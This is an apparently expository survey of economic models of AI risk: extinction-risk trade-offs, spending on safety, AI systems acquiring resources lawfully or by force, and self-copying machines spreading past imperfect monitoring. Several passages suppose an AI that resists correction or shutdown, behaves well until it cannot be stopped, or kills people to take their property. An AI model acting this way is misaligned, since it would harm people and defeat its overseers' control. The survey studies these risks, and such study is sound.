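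Engineers can improve direct alignment by making a system follow its operator's goals more reliably, but this would not settle a conflict between the shop and its customers, because the system would only serve the shop better. Laws and social norms have to settle that conflict, and economists have long experience designing rules for people with opposing interests.

A framework in Siegmann's agenda can be used to put both problems into one calculation. For every goal that an AI system might have after training, she writes down the probability of that goal, its value to the user and its value to everyone else. She also includes the cost of training. Take these invented numbers, with a training cost of 20:

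| Goal after training | Probability | Value to the user | Value to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 90% | 50 | −5 |
| Some other goal | 10% | −100 | −600 |

The user expects a gain of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 − 20 = 15, so the user goes ahead. Everyone else expects a loss of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 600 = 64.5. Most of this loss comes from the case where the AI has the wrong goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. But the user takes the risk because other people would bear most of the damage, which is a problem of distribution. If the user had to pay for that damage, the project would no longer be worthwhile.

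This is a good defence of economists who study who gains and who loses, since they are working on part of the alignment problem. But a liability rule influences an AI system through its operator, so it does little once the operator has lost control. An AI system could resist being switched off even if people shared the income from it equally.

### How a falling labour share could weaken control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) connect distribution and control more closely. They argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system planned a takeover, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

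They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence that they rarely notice, because the institutions need their work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore have to attract human workers and sell to human customers. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work also has a reason to keep them productive and listen to them.

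Next, AI replaces human work. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to competitors whose AI systems decide faster. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people still less competitive. As wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what most people want, because most people have less to spend. Governments that collect most of their revenue from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.

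The earlier illustration shows how much bargaining power workers could lose. With no machines, a strike by every human worker reduces output from 100 to zero. With 900 units of machine labour, the same strike reduces output by 7%, from 464 to 433, and owners could easily wait for it to end.

Losses in one part of society then make the others harder to defend. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. AI systems may also follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce each other until people can no longer direct resources or change important outcomes.

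In the milder result they describe, people stay wealthy through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen even if each business followed its instructions and the law.

A low labour share doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control, because they may own the machines. If people own all the machines in the illustration, they receive the full 464 and decide what to buy with it, even though the human labour share is only 7%. They could also threaten to withdraw the machines, which would be far more effective than withdrawing their own labour. But when the labour share is low, people's influence depends more on property, votes and law, and less on their labour being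 needed. If a few people own the machines, everyone else has only votes and law to rely on.

It is uncertain how well those would hold up. Retired people in democracies receive pensions and health care without working, which suggests that voters can protect people whom employers do not need. But their governments still depend on the work of younger people. The *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* guide compares an automated economy to countries that live on natural resources, where a small elite sometimes takes most of the revenue. Neither comparison is close, because governments have never had to deal with a population whose work was almost entirely unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about what would happen, but no direct test of it.

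Korinek and Stiglitz anticipated part of this argument in 2017. They warned that innovators might use their growing wealth to resist redistribution, and might no longer see a reason to support public education once machines were smart enough. These warnings weaken their more hopeful result about compensation. In the illustration, a tax of about 8% would be enough to compensate workers, but they would need it most when a strike would cost the owners least. So they would have a better chance of securing the tax while they still earned 67 than after their wages had fallen to 31.

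## Models that treat catastrophe as a probability

Charles Jones co-wrote the 2017 chapter in which AI could make output infinite in finite time. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks whether people should want rapid growth if it might kill them. He still treats AI as something people use to raise their consumption, but adds a chance that using it ends humanity. He attributes this danger to a misaligned superintelligence, both in that paper and in the abstract of the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Other economists have modeled catastrophe in much the same way.

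### When to stop

Suppose consumption per person grows at rate g for as long as people use an advanced AI, and each year of use carries a risk d of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume a constant amount forever. "40 years" of use therefore means 40 years' worth of growth and risk arriving at once.

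Write u(c) for the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming c, and count death as zero. People choose T to maximise

e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of use raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The same year brings a probability d of losing u(c). Gain and loss are equal when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d.

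The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using the AI only while this value is below g/d. The size of the population doesn't affect this rule, because a larger population increases the gain and the loss equally.

Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Spread over 40 years, that is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He sets the growth rate, g, at 10% and the annual risk of extinction, d, at 1%, and says he made up the risk figure. Since g/d is 10, people should use the AI until rising wealth has lifted the value of a year of life from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

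How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and humanity survives that period with probability e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

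When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%, so people stop much sooner.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

All three rows assume a yearly risk of 1%. At 2%, g/d is 5, which is below 6, so people should never start, whatever their γ. Jones considers both risk figures plausible. With log utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% reduces the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero.

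Faster growth doesn't help if the danger rises with it. If growth (g) and danger (d) both double, people stop at the same level of consumption after running the same total risk, but in half the time.

Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. In his formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would want to use AI for about 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction, compared with 4% for the average person. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person would still want to start using AI but the average person would not, so people may disagree about a shared danger simply because their incomes differ.

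### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people decide only once whether to adopt AI. If they do, either everyone dies immediately or growth rises from 2% to 10% for good. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk that people should accept.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
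| Growth of 10% a year and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption adds little utility. Utility today is 7 − 1, or 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Explosive growth, the most dramatic prediction of the earlier models, therefore remains possible but hardly changes the decision. With log utility, by contrast, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

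In the model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe much more than greater wealth does. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, and even cautious people should accept a risk of more than one in four. The trade-off is direct because a cure for cancer and a safer AI both reduce a person's chance of dying. Placing more weight on the distant future can raise the acceptable risk further, because future people would live longer too.

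The trade depends on treating extinction like any other cause of death. Jones acknowledges that his model does not distinguish between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In both models, people can only take the risk or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and lets people pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

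How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would halve the remaining removable risk.

Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This spending removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. The calculation puts no value on future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best share to 29.5%.

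Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and almost always zero in the rest. By his approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and the best level of spending would be zero.

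In a talk in August 2025, Jones said that spending about $100 billion on safety, a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. At the end of a talk in July, he had asked what evidence there is that such spending works. His model doesn't provide any, because he assumes the effectiveness of safety work. A government could use the model to set a budget, but it would need other sources for an estimate of effectiveness and for projects to fund.

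### Several routes to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner replace the single risk with four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it is aligned at first, there is a probability p₄ that it will not accept correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The chance of catastrophe is

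p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner choose other combinations to match public estimates from well-known people, which range from under 0.01% to over 95%. They caution that the individual probabilities are their own illustrations.

They describe five ways in which an AI could cause a catastrophe after taking over:

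- It pursues something people have no use for, such as paperclips, and diverts all energy and materials to it.
- It provides most of what people want but leaves out something essential, such as fresh water.
- It produces something lethal because its goal wrongly counts that thing as good.
- It lets the side effects of growth build up, including pollution and people's loss of purpose.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on it.

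Growiec and Prettner assume that any AI takeover would be by a single AI and that people could never reverse it. They also assume that slow human decisions would hold back an economy that people still controlled. Growth is therefore 1.75% a year without a takeover and, in their main example, 30% with one. These assumptions rule out explosive growth under human control. Without a takeover, the model has no existential risk from AI, because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse.

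In their main example, where γ is 1.5 and people discount the future at 3% a year, people should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, they should go ahead only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, they should never go ahead. But with log utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

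The 0.28% figure also depends on an unusually high value of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. Using Jones's 6 in their example, with everything else unchanged, would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their case against building transformative AI therefore depends much more on how they value life than on what the AI might do.

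They also estimate how much consumption people would give up for safety. They use log utility, which lowers their value of a year of life to about 11 years of consumption. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. This is less drastic than it sounds, because at 30% growth their consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years.

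Growiec and Prettner add that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even under the estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. But their calculation applies after a takeover, which has only a 0.5% chance of happening in the scenario they match to LeCun. Someone who shared his view would therefore pay far less before a takeover.

Their broader complaint about underinvestment is easier to defend. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even a hundredfold increase since then would bring spending to only a twentieth of Jones's $100 billion. After the repeated rejections, the journal *Economic Modelling* published their paper in 2026, according to *AI Doom*, Growiec's web page listing his work on the subject.

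### Waiting for information

People might also learn how dangerous AI is before they use it everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back, much as schools might struggle to remove chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

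Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one example, people start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the belief falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

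In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. They assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress increases the potential damage. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with a very large future gain. Faster progress therefore favours slower adoption when the potential damage is large, but it favours faster adoption in sectors where the potential damage is smaller than the output they would gain.

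Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They are mainly concerned with people misusing AI, for instance to spread disinformation. They measure the damage in lost output and do not model extinction.

### Where the AI's goal is missing

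These economists took the danger seriously while treating AI as an input. But except in some of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI in their models doesn't make choices, own anything or take anything.

In Jones's first model, an AI that wanted paperclips and an AI that wanted political power would both appear as the same 1% risk. Growiec and Prettner come closer to modeling what an AI chooses, the first entry point. But the acceptable risk they calculate, 0.28%, depends only on the odds and timing of extinction, so it would be the same whatever their misaligned AI's objective.

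Leaving out the AI's choices also matters for Acemoglu and Lensman's advice. They assume that the timing of a disaster doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology, so every year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. But a misaligned AI might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Until then, its record would look just like a safe AI's, and a government that followed the model would speed up adoption as the danger grew.

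Jones's models also lack the second entry point, what an AI owns or consumes, because the AI has no income of its own. Humanity either dies out or enjoys all the extra consumption, so the models leave out the possibility that people survive but AI systems keep most of what the economy produces.

Jones also assumes that people can switch the AI off after 4.5 years and keep everything it has produced. This leaves out loss of control, which belongs at the third entry point. If the AI could refuse to be switched off, the yearly risk would continue and catastrophe would become almost certain over time. In Jones's first model, people who could never switch the AI off should not start using it, even at a yearly risk of 1%.

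Such models are still useful for deciding how much risk is worth taking. At Jones's starting value of 6, each extra percentage point of growth justifies at most a sixth of a percentage point of yearly extinction risk. Suppose a company could add three points to growth by letting its AI systems act with less supervision. By Jones's rule, this would be worthwhile only if it added less than half a percentage point to the yearly risk. To estimate the added risk, an economist needs a model in which risk depends on what the AI systems do.

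## Models in which AI systems claim resources for themselves

AI systems with their own goals would need energy, land and computing power to pursue them, and people need some of the same resources. Few economists have modelled this competition. Korinek did so in two conference talks in 2018, seven years before Byrnes complained that economics courses teach people to stop asking what goals machines might have.

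### Dropping the line between agents and objects

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, summarised how economists usually distinguish people from machines.

| | People are agents | Machines are objects |
|---|---|---|
| Spending they absorb | Consumption | Investment |
| Services they supply | Labour | Capital |
| What describes their behaviour | Preferences | Technology |
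| How their numbers change | A rule for population growth | A rule for building up capital |

The two columns match row by row. A worker eats lunch, a computer draws electricity, and both then produce something, but economists count the lunch as a benefit and the electricity as a cost. Korinek proposed treating people and machines alike, as entities that absorb resources, supply services and multiply. If N is the number of people or machines now and each absorbs resources x, the number in the next period is

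N′ = G(x) × N.

The growth function G rises with x. At the subsistence level of x, G equals 1 and numbers hold steady. Below it, numbers shrink.

A machine doesn't need to be conscious to fit this description. In the slides *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) drew on an argument by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system reasons to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources. If they are right, an economist can study the competition for resources without knowing the machines' final goals.

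Korinek's explanation for why others missed this resembles the critics' charge. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, he says a "human-centric mindset" blinds people to what is happening in AI. He was thinking more of how easily machines can replace human skills and influence their users than of goals that developers did not intend.

The equations are very general, which is also a weakness. Korinek applies them to horses, which lived alongside people for centuries until tractors replaced them on farms. Horses absorb resources, supply services and multiply, but they were never going to take control from people. He also relabels investment as "machine absorption", and puts it at 18% of American GDP in 2018, against 68% for human consumption. But companies chose that investment because they expected people to profit from it, so the figure doesn't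 show machines claiming resources for themselves.

### When machines help people and when they crowd them out

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a worked version with one input that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α),

where T is the fixed input, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The economy is in a steady state when output exactly covers everyone's subsistence. Korinek calls the set of possible steady states the absorption frontier. It shows how many people and how many machines the economy can support at the same time.

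To illustrate with invented numbers, let α be one half and T be 100 units of land. Each person has a productivity of 1, and each person or machine needs 1 unit of output a year. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people.

Suppose first that a machine is only as productive as a person. Adding one to the 100 people raises output by about half a unit, but the machine uses a whole unit. The economy can support 100 people and machines in total, so each machine takes the place of a person.

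Machines begin to help people once they produce more at the margin than they absorb. In this example, they must be more than twice as productive as a person. If they are four times as productive, the first machine adds about 2 units and absorbs 1, which leaves enough for another person. The table shows some of the steady states then possible.

| | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person | Land owned by people |
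|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 100% |
| As many people as possible | 133 | 67 | 200 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Shared ownership of land | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.17 | 56% |
| Machines only | 0 | 400 | 400 | – | 0% |

In the second row, machines have doubled output and the economy supports a third more people. Yet a person's work pays only a quarter of what that person needs to live, and rent from land covers the rest. Korinek explained in a 2022 AEI interview, *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, that comparative advantage does not prevent this.

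Korinek interprets the second row in two ways. Either people own the machines, or the machines are free but "broke" because they earn just enough to keep running. The numbers are the same either way, so calling the machines capital or free workers makes no difference here, provided people own all the land.

In the last row, machines produce entirely for other machines. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy doesn't need human customers, contrary to common belief. The machines' need for electricity, chips and repairs can sustain demand, and output in the example is higher than in any other row.

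In Korinek's model, human wages and the human population fall towards zero if machine productivity keeps growing, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems never acquire property, if machines have no use for the scarce inputs people need, or if human work remains essential for something the machines need. Only the first condition depends directly on law. Engineers and the machines themselves could undermine the other two by finding new uses for land or replacements for human work.

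### Getting rich within the law

Korinek describes two ways for machines to gain control of resources. They can do so within the system of property rights, by starting with some wealth, being more productive or saving more patiently. He also mentions agency rents as a possible source of machine wealth. Machines can also go outside the system by outwitting people or using force. Computer viruses, one of his examples, take computing power without the owner's permission.

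In the speculative last section of their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz describe AI systems that acquire resources lawfully. At first, the systems mostly buy things of little interest to people, such as silicon. They are productive and trade on good terms, so the economy appears to be in an ordinary boom. As the systems multiply, they also bid for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay. The human population could then fall without anyone starving, if enough people decided that they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

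Korinek and Stiglitz also consider wealthy people who use technology to make themselves far more intelligent. This group might pull so far ahead that economists could treat it as a separate species. Everyone else would then face the same competition from it.

The lawful route can be slow. As an illustration, suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth and it grows by 10% a year, while people's wealth grows by 5%. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after t years is

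(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^t.

The AI systems own about 9% after 50 years, half after 99 years and 99% after 200 years. This happens without any theft, and people's own wealth still grows 125-fold after 99 years and about 17,000-fold after 200.

Whether people live well depends on what they need to buy. They could afford far more manufactured goods than before. But if the supply of land is fixed and its price rises in line with total wealth, they could afford only half as much land after 99 years, and less than a hundredth as much after 200.

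The calculation would be the same if the owners of the faster-growing wealth were human. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a scenario in which a small elite uses AI to absorb much of the world economy and no longer needs anyone else's work. He thinks fears of superintelligence have overshadowed this danger, which is almost the reverse of Byrnes's complaint. People outside the elite could end up in much the same position whether the elite or AI systems took the resources, though it might be possible to persuade or overthrow an elite but not AI systems.

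Korinek's September talk lists three policies: a guaranteed subsistence income, steering technology in a safer direction, and a human "reservation". The reservation would give people rights to land and energy that they were not allowed to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that a ban on sales might be necessary because AI systems may be more patient than people and earn more from the same land, so they would offer prices that most owners would accept. Each sale would be voluntary, but together the sales would move the economy from the second row of the table towards the last.

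They doubt that governments could halt progress before this point, because a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman AI.

A reservation works only if AI systems respect it. Korinek and Stiglitz recognise this, but mostly in footnotes. In one, they acknowledge the risk that an advanced AI eradicates humanity because people stand in the way of its goals. In another, they write that people might be no more able to control superintelligent machines than a two-year-old could enforce property rights against adults. In a third, they add that their proposals assume AI systems don't use their powers to cancel people's rights. So two prominent economists had seen the loss-of-control problem by 2017, but they left it out of their analysis because they had chosen to study an economy whose institutions survive.

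### What became of Korinek's framework

Korinek and Stiglitz cited a working paper on the framework, "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents," in 2017. It seems never to have been published in a journal, and Korinek's CV from June 2025 still listed it as a working paper (Korinek 2025).

Other economists appear to have made little use of it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) reviews earlier work and cites a 2018 argument by Joshua Gans as a rare case of an economist asking what a misaligned AI would have reason to do. Gans had suggested that a paperclip-making AI might not seize everything, because it could not control the other AIs it would need to do so. Thompson's review does not mention Korinek's talks from the same year. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh were still presenting an economy of AI agents as a set of open questions. This is limited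 evidence about the profession, but it fits the view that an economist could give machines a claim on resources without changing how others modelled them.

Korinek returned to the idea in *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which describes two stages of change. In the first, AI replaces workers but people remain the consumers, so governments can tax consumption. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption misses most of the economy.

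They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. A larger harvest feeds people now but leaves less to grow. In their simple version, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%.

In the wealth illustration, a 4% tax would cut the growth of AI wealth from 10% to 6%. Even if people spent all the revenue, the AI systems would need about 485 years to own half of all wealth. A 5% tax would hold their share at 1%. But Korinek and Lockwood, like most economists who study taxes, assume that the government can collect them.

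### Taking by force

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a post answering Cowen's call for formal models, removes that protection. It starts with a standard exchange economy, in which several consumers each own some of every good and nobody produces anything. They trade at market prices, and each buys the best bundle they can afford by selling what they own. In equilibrium, demand for each good equals its supply.

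One consumer is then a superintelligent AI with an extra choice, k. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills the others before trading begins and takes what they own. Its budget is

(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of everyone's goods).

The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is short. After killing everyone, the AI has all of every good. Trading can't give it more of anything, and having more of a good never makes it worse off.

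The result follows almost directly from the assumptions that killing costs nothing and always succeeds, that dead people leave all their goods behind, and that the AI places no value on anyone else's life. The post concedes that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating". It argues that agents in ordinary models refrain from violence because economists never give them the option. The model is useful for demonstrating this, but it can't show how likely a real AI is to have such an option or such preferences.

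According to the post, readers who reject its conclusion should say which assumption they reject. Some may think that AI will never be strong enough, in which case, the post argues, they should support safeguards to keep it that way. The post leaves the question of how AI's power grows to other work, such as the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes's model of self-promoting machines. Other readers may expect developers to choose safe goals. An AI that could be fully satisfied without violence would gain nothing by killing, but nobody yet knows how to specify such a goal and reliably instil it.

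A high enough cost of seizure reverses the result, as in the earlier illustration of an AI that could gain 3 by trading with people or seize property worth 40. The result can also change if living people produce things the AI wants, as one reader of the post suggested. Suppose the gain of 3 from trade recurs every year. If the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, that stream is worth 3/0.05 = 60, more than the 40 it could seize, so it prefers to trade. At a discount rate of 10%, the stream is worth only 30, and the AI seizes the property. Another reader thought trade might break down because a superintelligence could spot every bad bargain people were willing to make. People would then either lose steadily or stop trading, and taking their property would be the only profitable option.

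Thompson explores these possibilities more fully by modeling an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only part of what they have to keep them from leaving.

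When people can't escape either, a patient AI still has a reason to leave them something. Say it can take 100 this year but only 10 in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. Or it can tax them 30 every year. Taxing is better if the AI values next year's zinc at more than about 78% of this year's, since

100 − 30 = 70, and 70/(100 − 10) ≈ 0.78.

Finally, if the AI will have only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI may then pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. Cowen shared the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) as one economist's contribution to the modelling he had asked for.

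This optimism depends on the AI needing people to produce the zinc. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that it would. But if the AI could cheaply build machines to do their work, it could seize the mines and run them itself. If this gave it 40 a year instead of 10, it would get more than the tax of 30, so it would seize everything however patient it was. A more patient AI would have even more reason to do so, because it would value the future years of 40 more highly.

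Even Thompson's better outcomes are often bad. Under the taxing AI, people survive and keep working but have lost control. He compares such an AI to an autocrat or a slave owner who keeps people healthy because they are productive.

### Which ordinary conclusions survive

In Korinek's model, as in standard models, wages fall as machines that can replace workers become more productive, whatever the machines' goals. Automation also still raises total output. But output is a much weaker indicator of human welfare, because it is highest in the table when no humans are alive.

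When AI systems can acquire resources for themselves, lawfully or unlawfully, they can keep what they earn, so it is no longer true that every unit of output is some person's income. If they acquire resources lawfully, ownership still determines who gets what, and Korinek and Stiglitz's case for taxing land becomes stronger, because people need income from rent to survive once their wages fall below subsistence.

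If an AI can easily take property and has no use for human work, people who own all the land and every company share would be no safer than people who own nothing. A government could not compensate them, because it would have no power to collect the necessary taxes.

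## Models that ask whether markets would restrain misaligned AI

A market can get useful work out of people who don't care about their customers, because customers pay only for what they want. Some economists have asked whether prices could restrain misaligned AI in the same way. Their models still treat AI as an input that firms own, but give it an objective that differs from its owner's. The AI can waste or redirect resources, but it can't take anything by force.

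### Machines that copy themselves

In April 2023 Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of AI risk that included selection. Six months later, the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted the abstract of a paper with such a model, by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. They have since revised the paper.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy that runs on hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. A machine is one unit of hardware plus the software that controls it, and it wears out after one round of production. The owner decides how much electricity the machine gets, and the software decides what the machine makes. It first makes h new machines, then consumption goods with the remaining output. Each new machine carries a copy of the same software, so it inherits any tendency to make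 too many machines.

In an invented example, 100 units of electricity and H machines together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output. Replacing the machines takes H units, and people consume the rest. Consumption is highest with 100 machines, which produce 200 units. Each machine then makes one replacement (h = 1) and one unit of consumption goods.

Suppose a copying error gives one of the 100 machines an h of 1.1. It makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumption goods. If firms can't tell the machines apart, they give each one the same amount of electricity, and the number of faulty machines grows by 10% per generation while the others only replace themselves. After 49 generations, most of the machines are faulty.

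| | Machines | Output | New machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for people | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| After 49 generations | 206 | 269 | 216 | 53 |
| Only machines | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Software with an even higher h can then spread in the same way, until the machines produce only machines. This can happen even if the software does not plan or know that people exist. As in Korinek's example, output is highest when machines produce only for other machines.

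In the last row, people still own every machine and all the electricity, but this property is worthless because nobody can use it to make anything people want. Owners could unplug their machines, though no single owner would gain by doing so. If the machines were divided equally, each person's share would still be worthless.

### What buyers can see

The outcome depends on transparency, which in this model means how much buyers know about a machine's software. If buyers know the software exactly, machines with different software can sell at different prices. In the illustration, an ordinary machine costs 1 to buy and 1 to run, and it yields consumption goods worth 1 and a replacement worth 1, so its owner breaks even. If copies of the faulty machine sell for nothing, running it would earn its owner 0.9 from consumption goods but cost 1 in electricity, so the owner leaves it unplugged and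 the fault dies out.

If the software is fully transparent, every market equilibrium in the model is efficient, and Ely and Szentes show that suitable prices can also keep the equilibrium stable. If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price, and the only stable equilibrium has no consumption.

Ely and Szentes's main theorem covers the cases in between, where buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with a random error of at most a. They prove that any error, however small, leaves zero consumption as the only stable outcome, so even very accurate monitoring is far less effective than perfect transparency.

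The proof compares a faulty machine's advantage with its chance of being caught. Even if firms destroy all of its copies whenever the reading is too high for an ordinary machine, its growth per generation is at least

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and large errors are rarer than small ones, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 0.1. A machine with an h of 1.05 gets caught 12.5% of the time, so its type shrinks by about 8% per generation. A machine with an h of 1.01 gets caught only 0.5% of the time, and its type grows by about 0.5%. Making the fault five times smaller cuts its advantage to a fifth, but it cuts the chance of detection to a twenty-fifth. A small enough fault can therefore always spread.

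The faulty type may spread slowly. At 0.5% per generation, it takes about 140 generations to double. The theorem shows where the economy can settle but not how long it takes to get there, so people might have a long time to notice and respond.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors close to the maximum are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, firms would catch the machine with an h of 1.01 about 5% of the time, and its type would shrink by 4% per generation as long as firms destroyed every machine they caught. Whether imperfect monitoring fails therefore depends on whether tiny faults are much harder to detect than slightly larger ones. That is plausible for complex software, but nobody has measured it.

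### Breeding and natural selection

Ely and Szentes assume that owners can always unplug a machine, which favours people. Their other assumptions strongly favour the machines, because people can't change the software and each machine loads its own code onto everything it builds. If firms could install trusted software on new hardware, a faulty machine would still build too much hardware, but its fault would not spread. Developers can currently do this because they decide which model runs on a new chip. The theorem is more relevant to a future in which AI systems train or configure their successors and people can't fully check the result.

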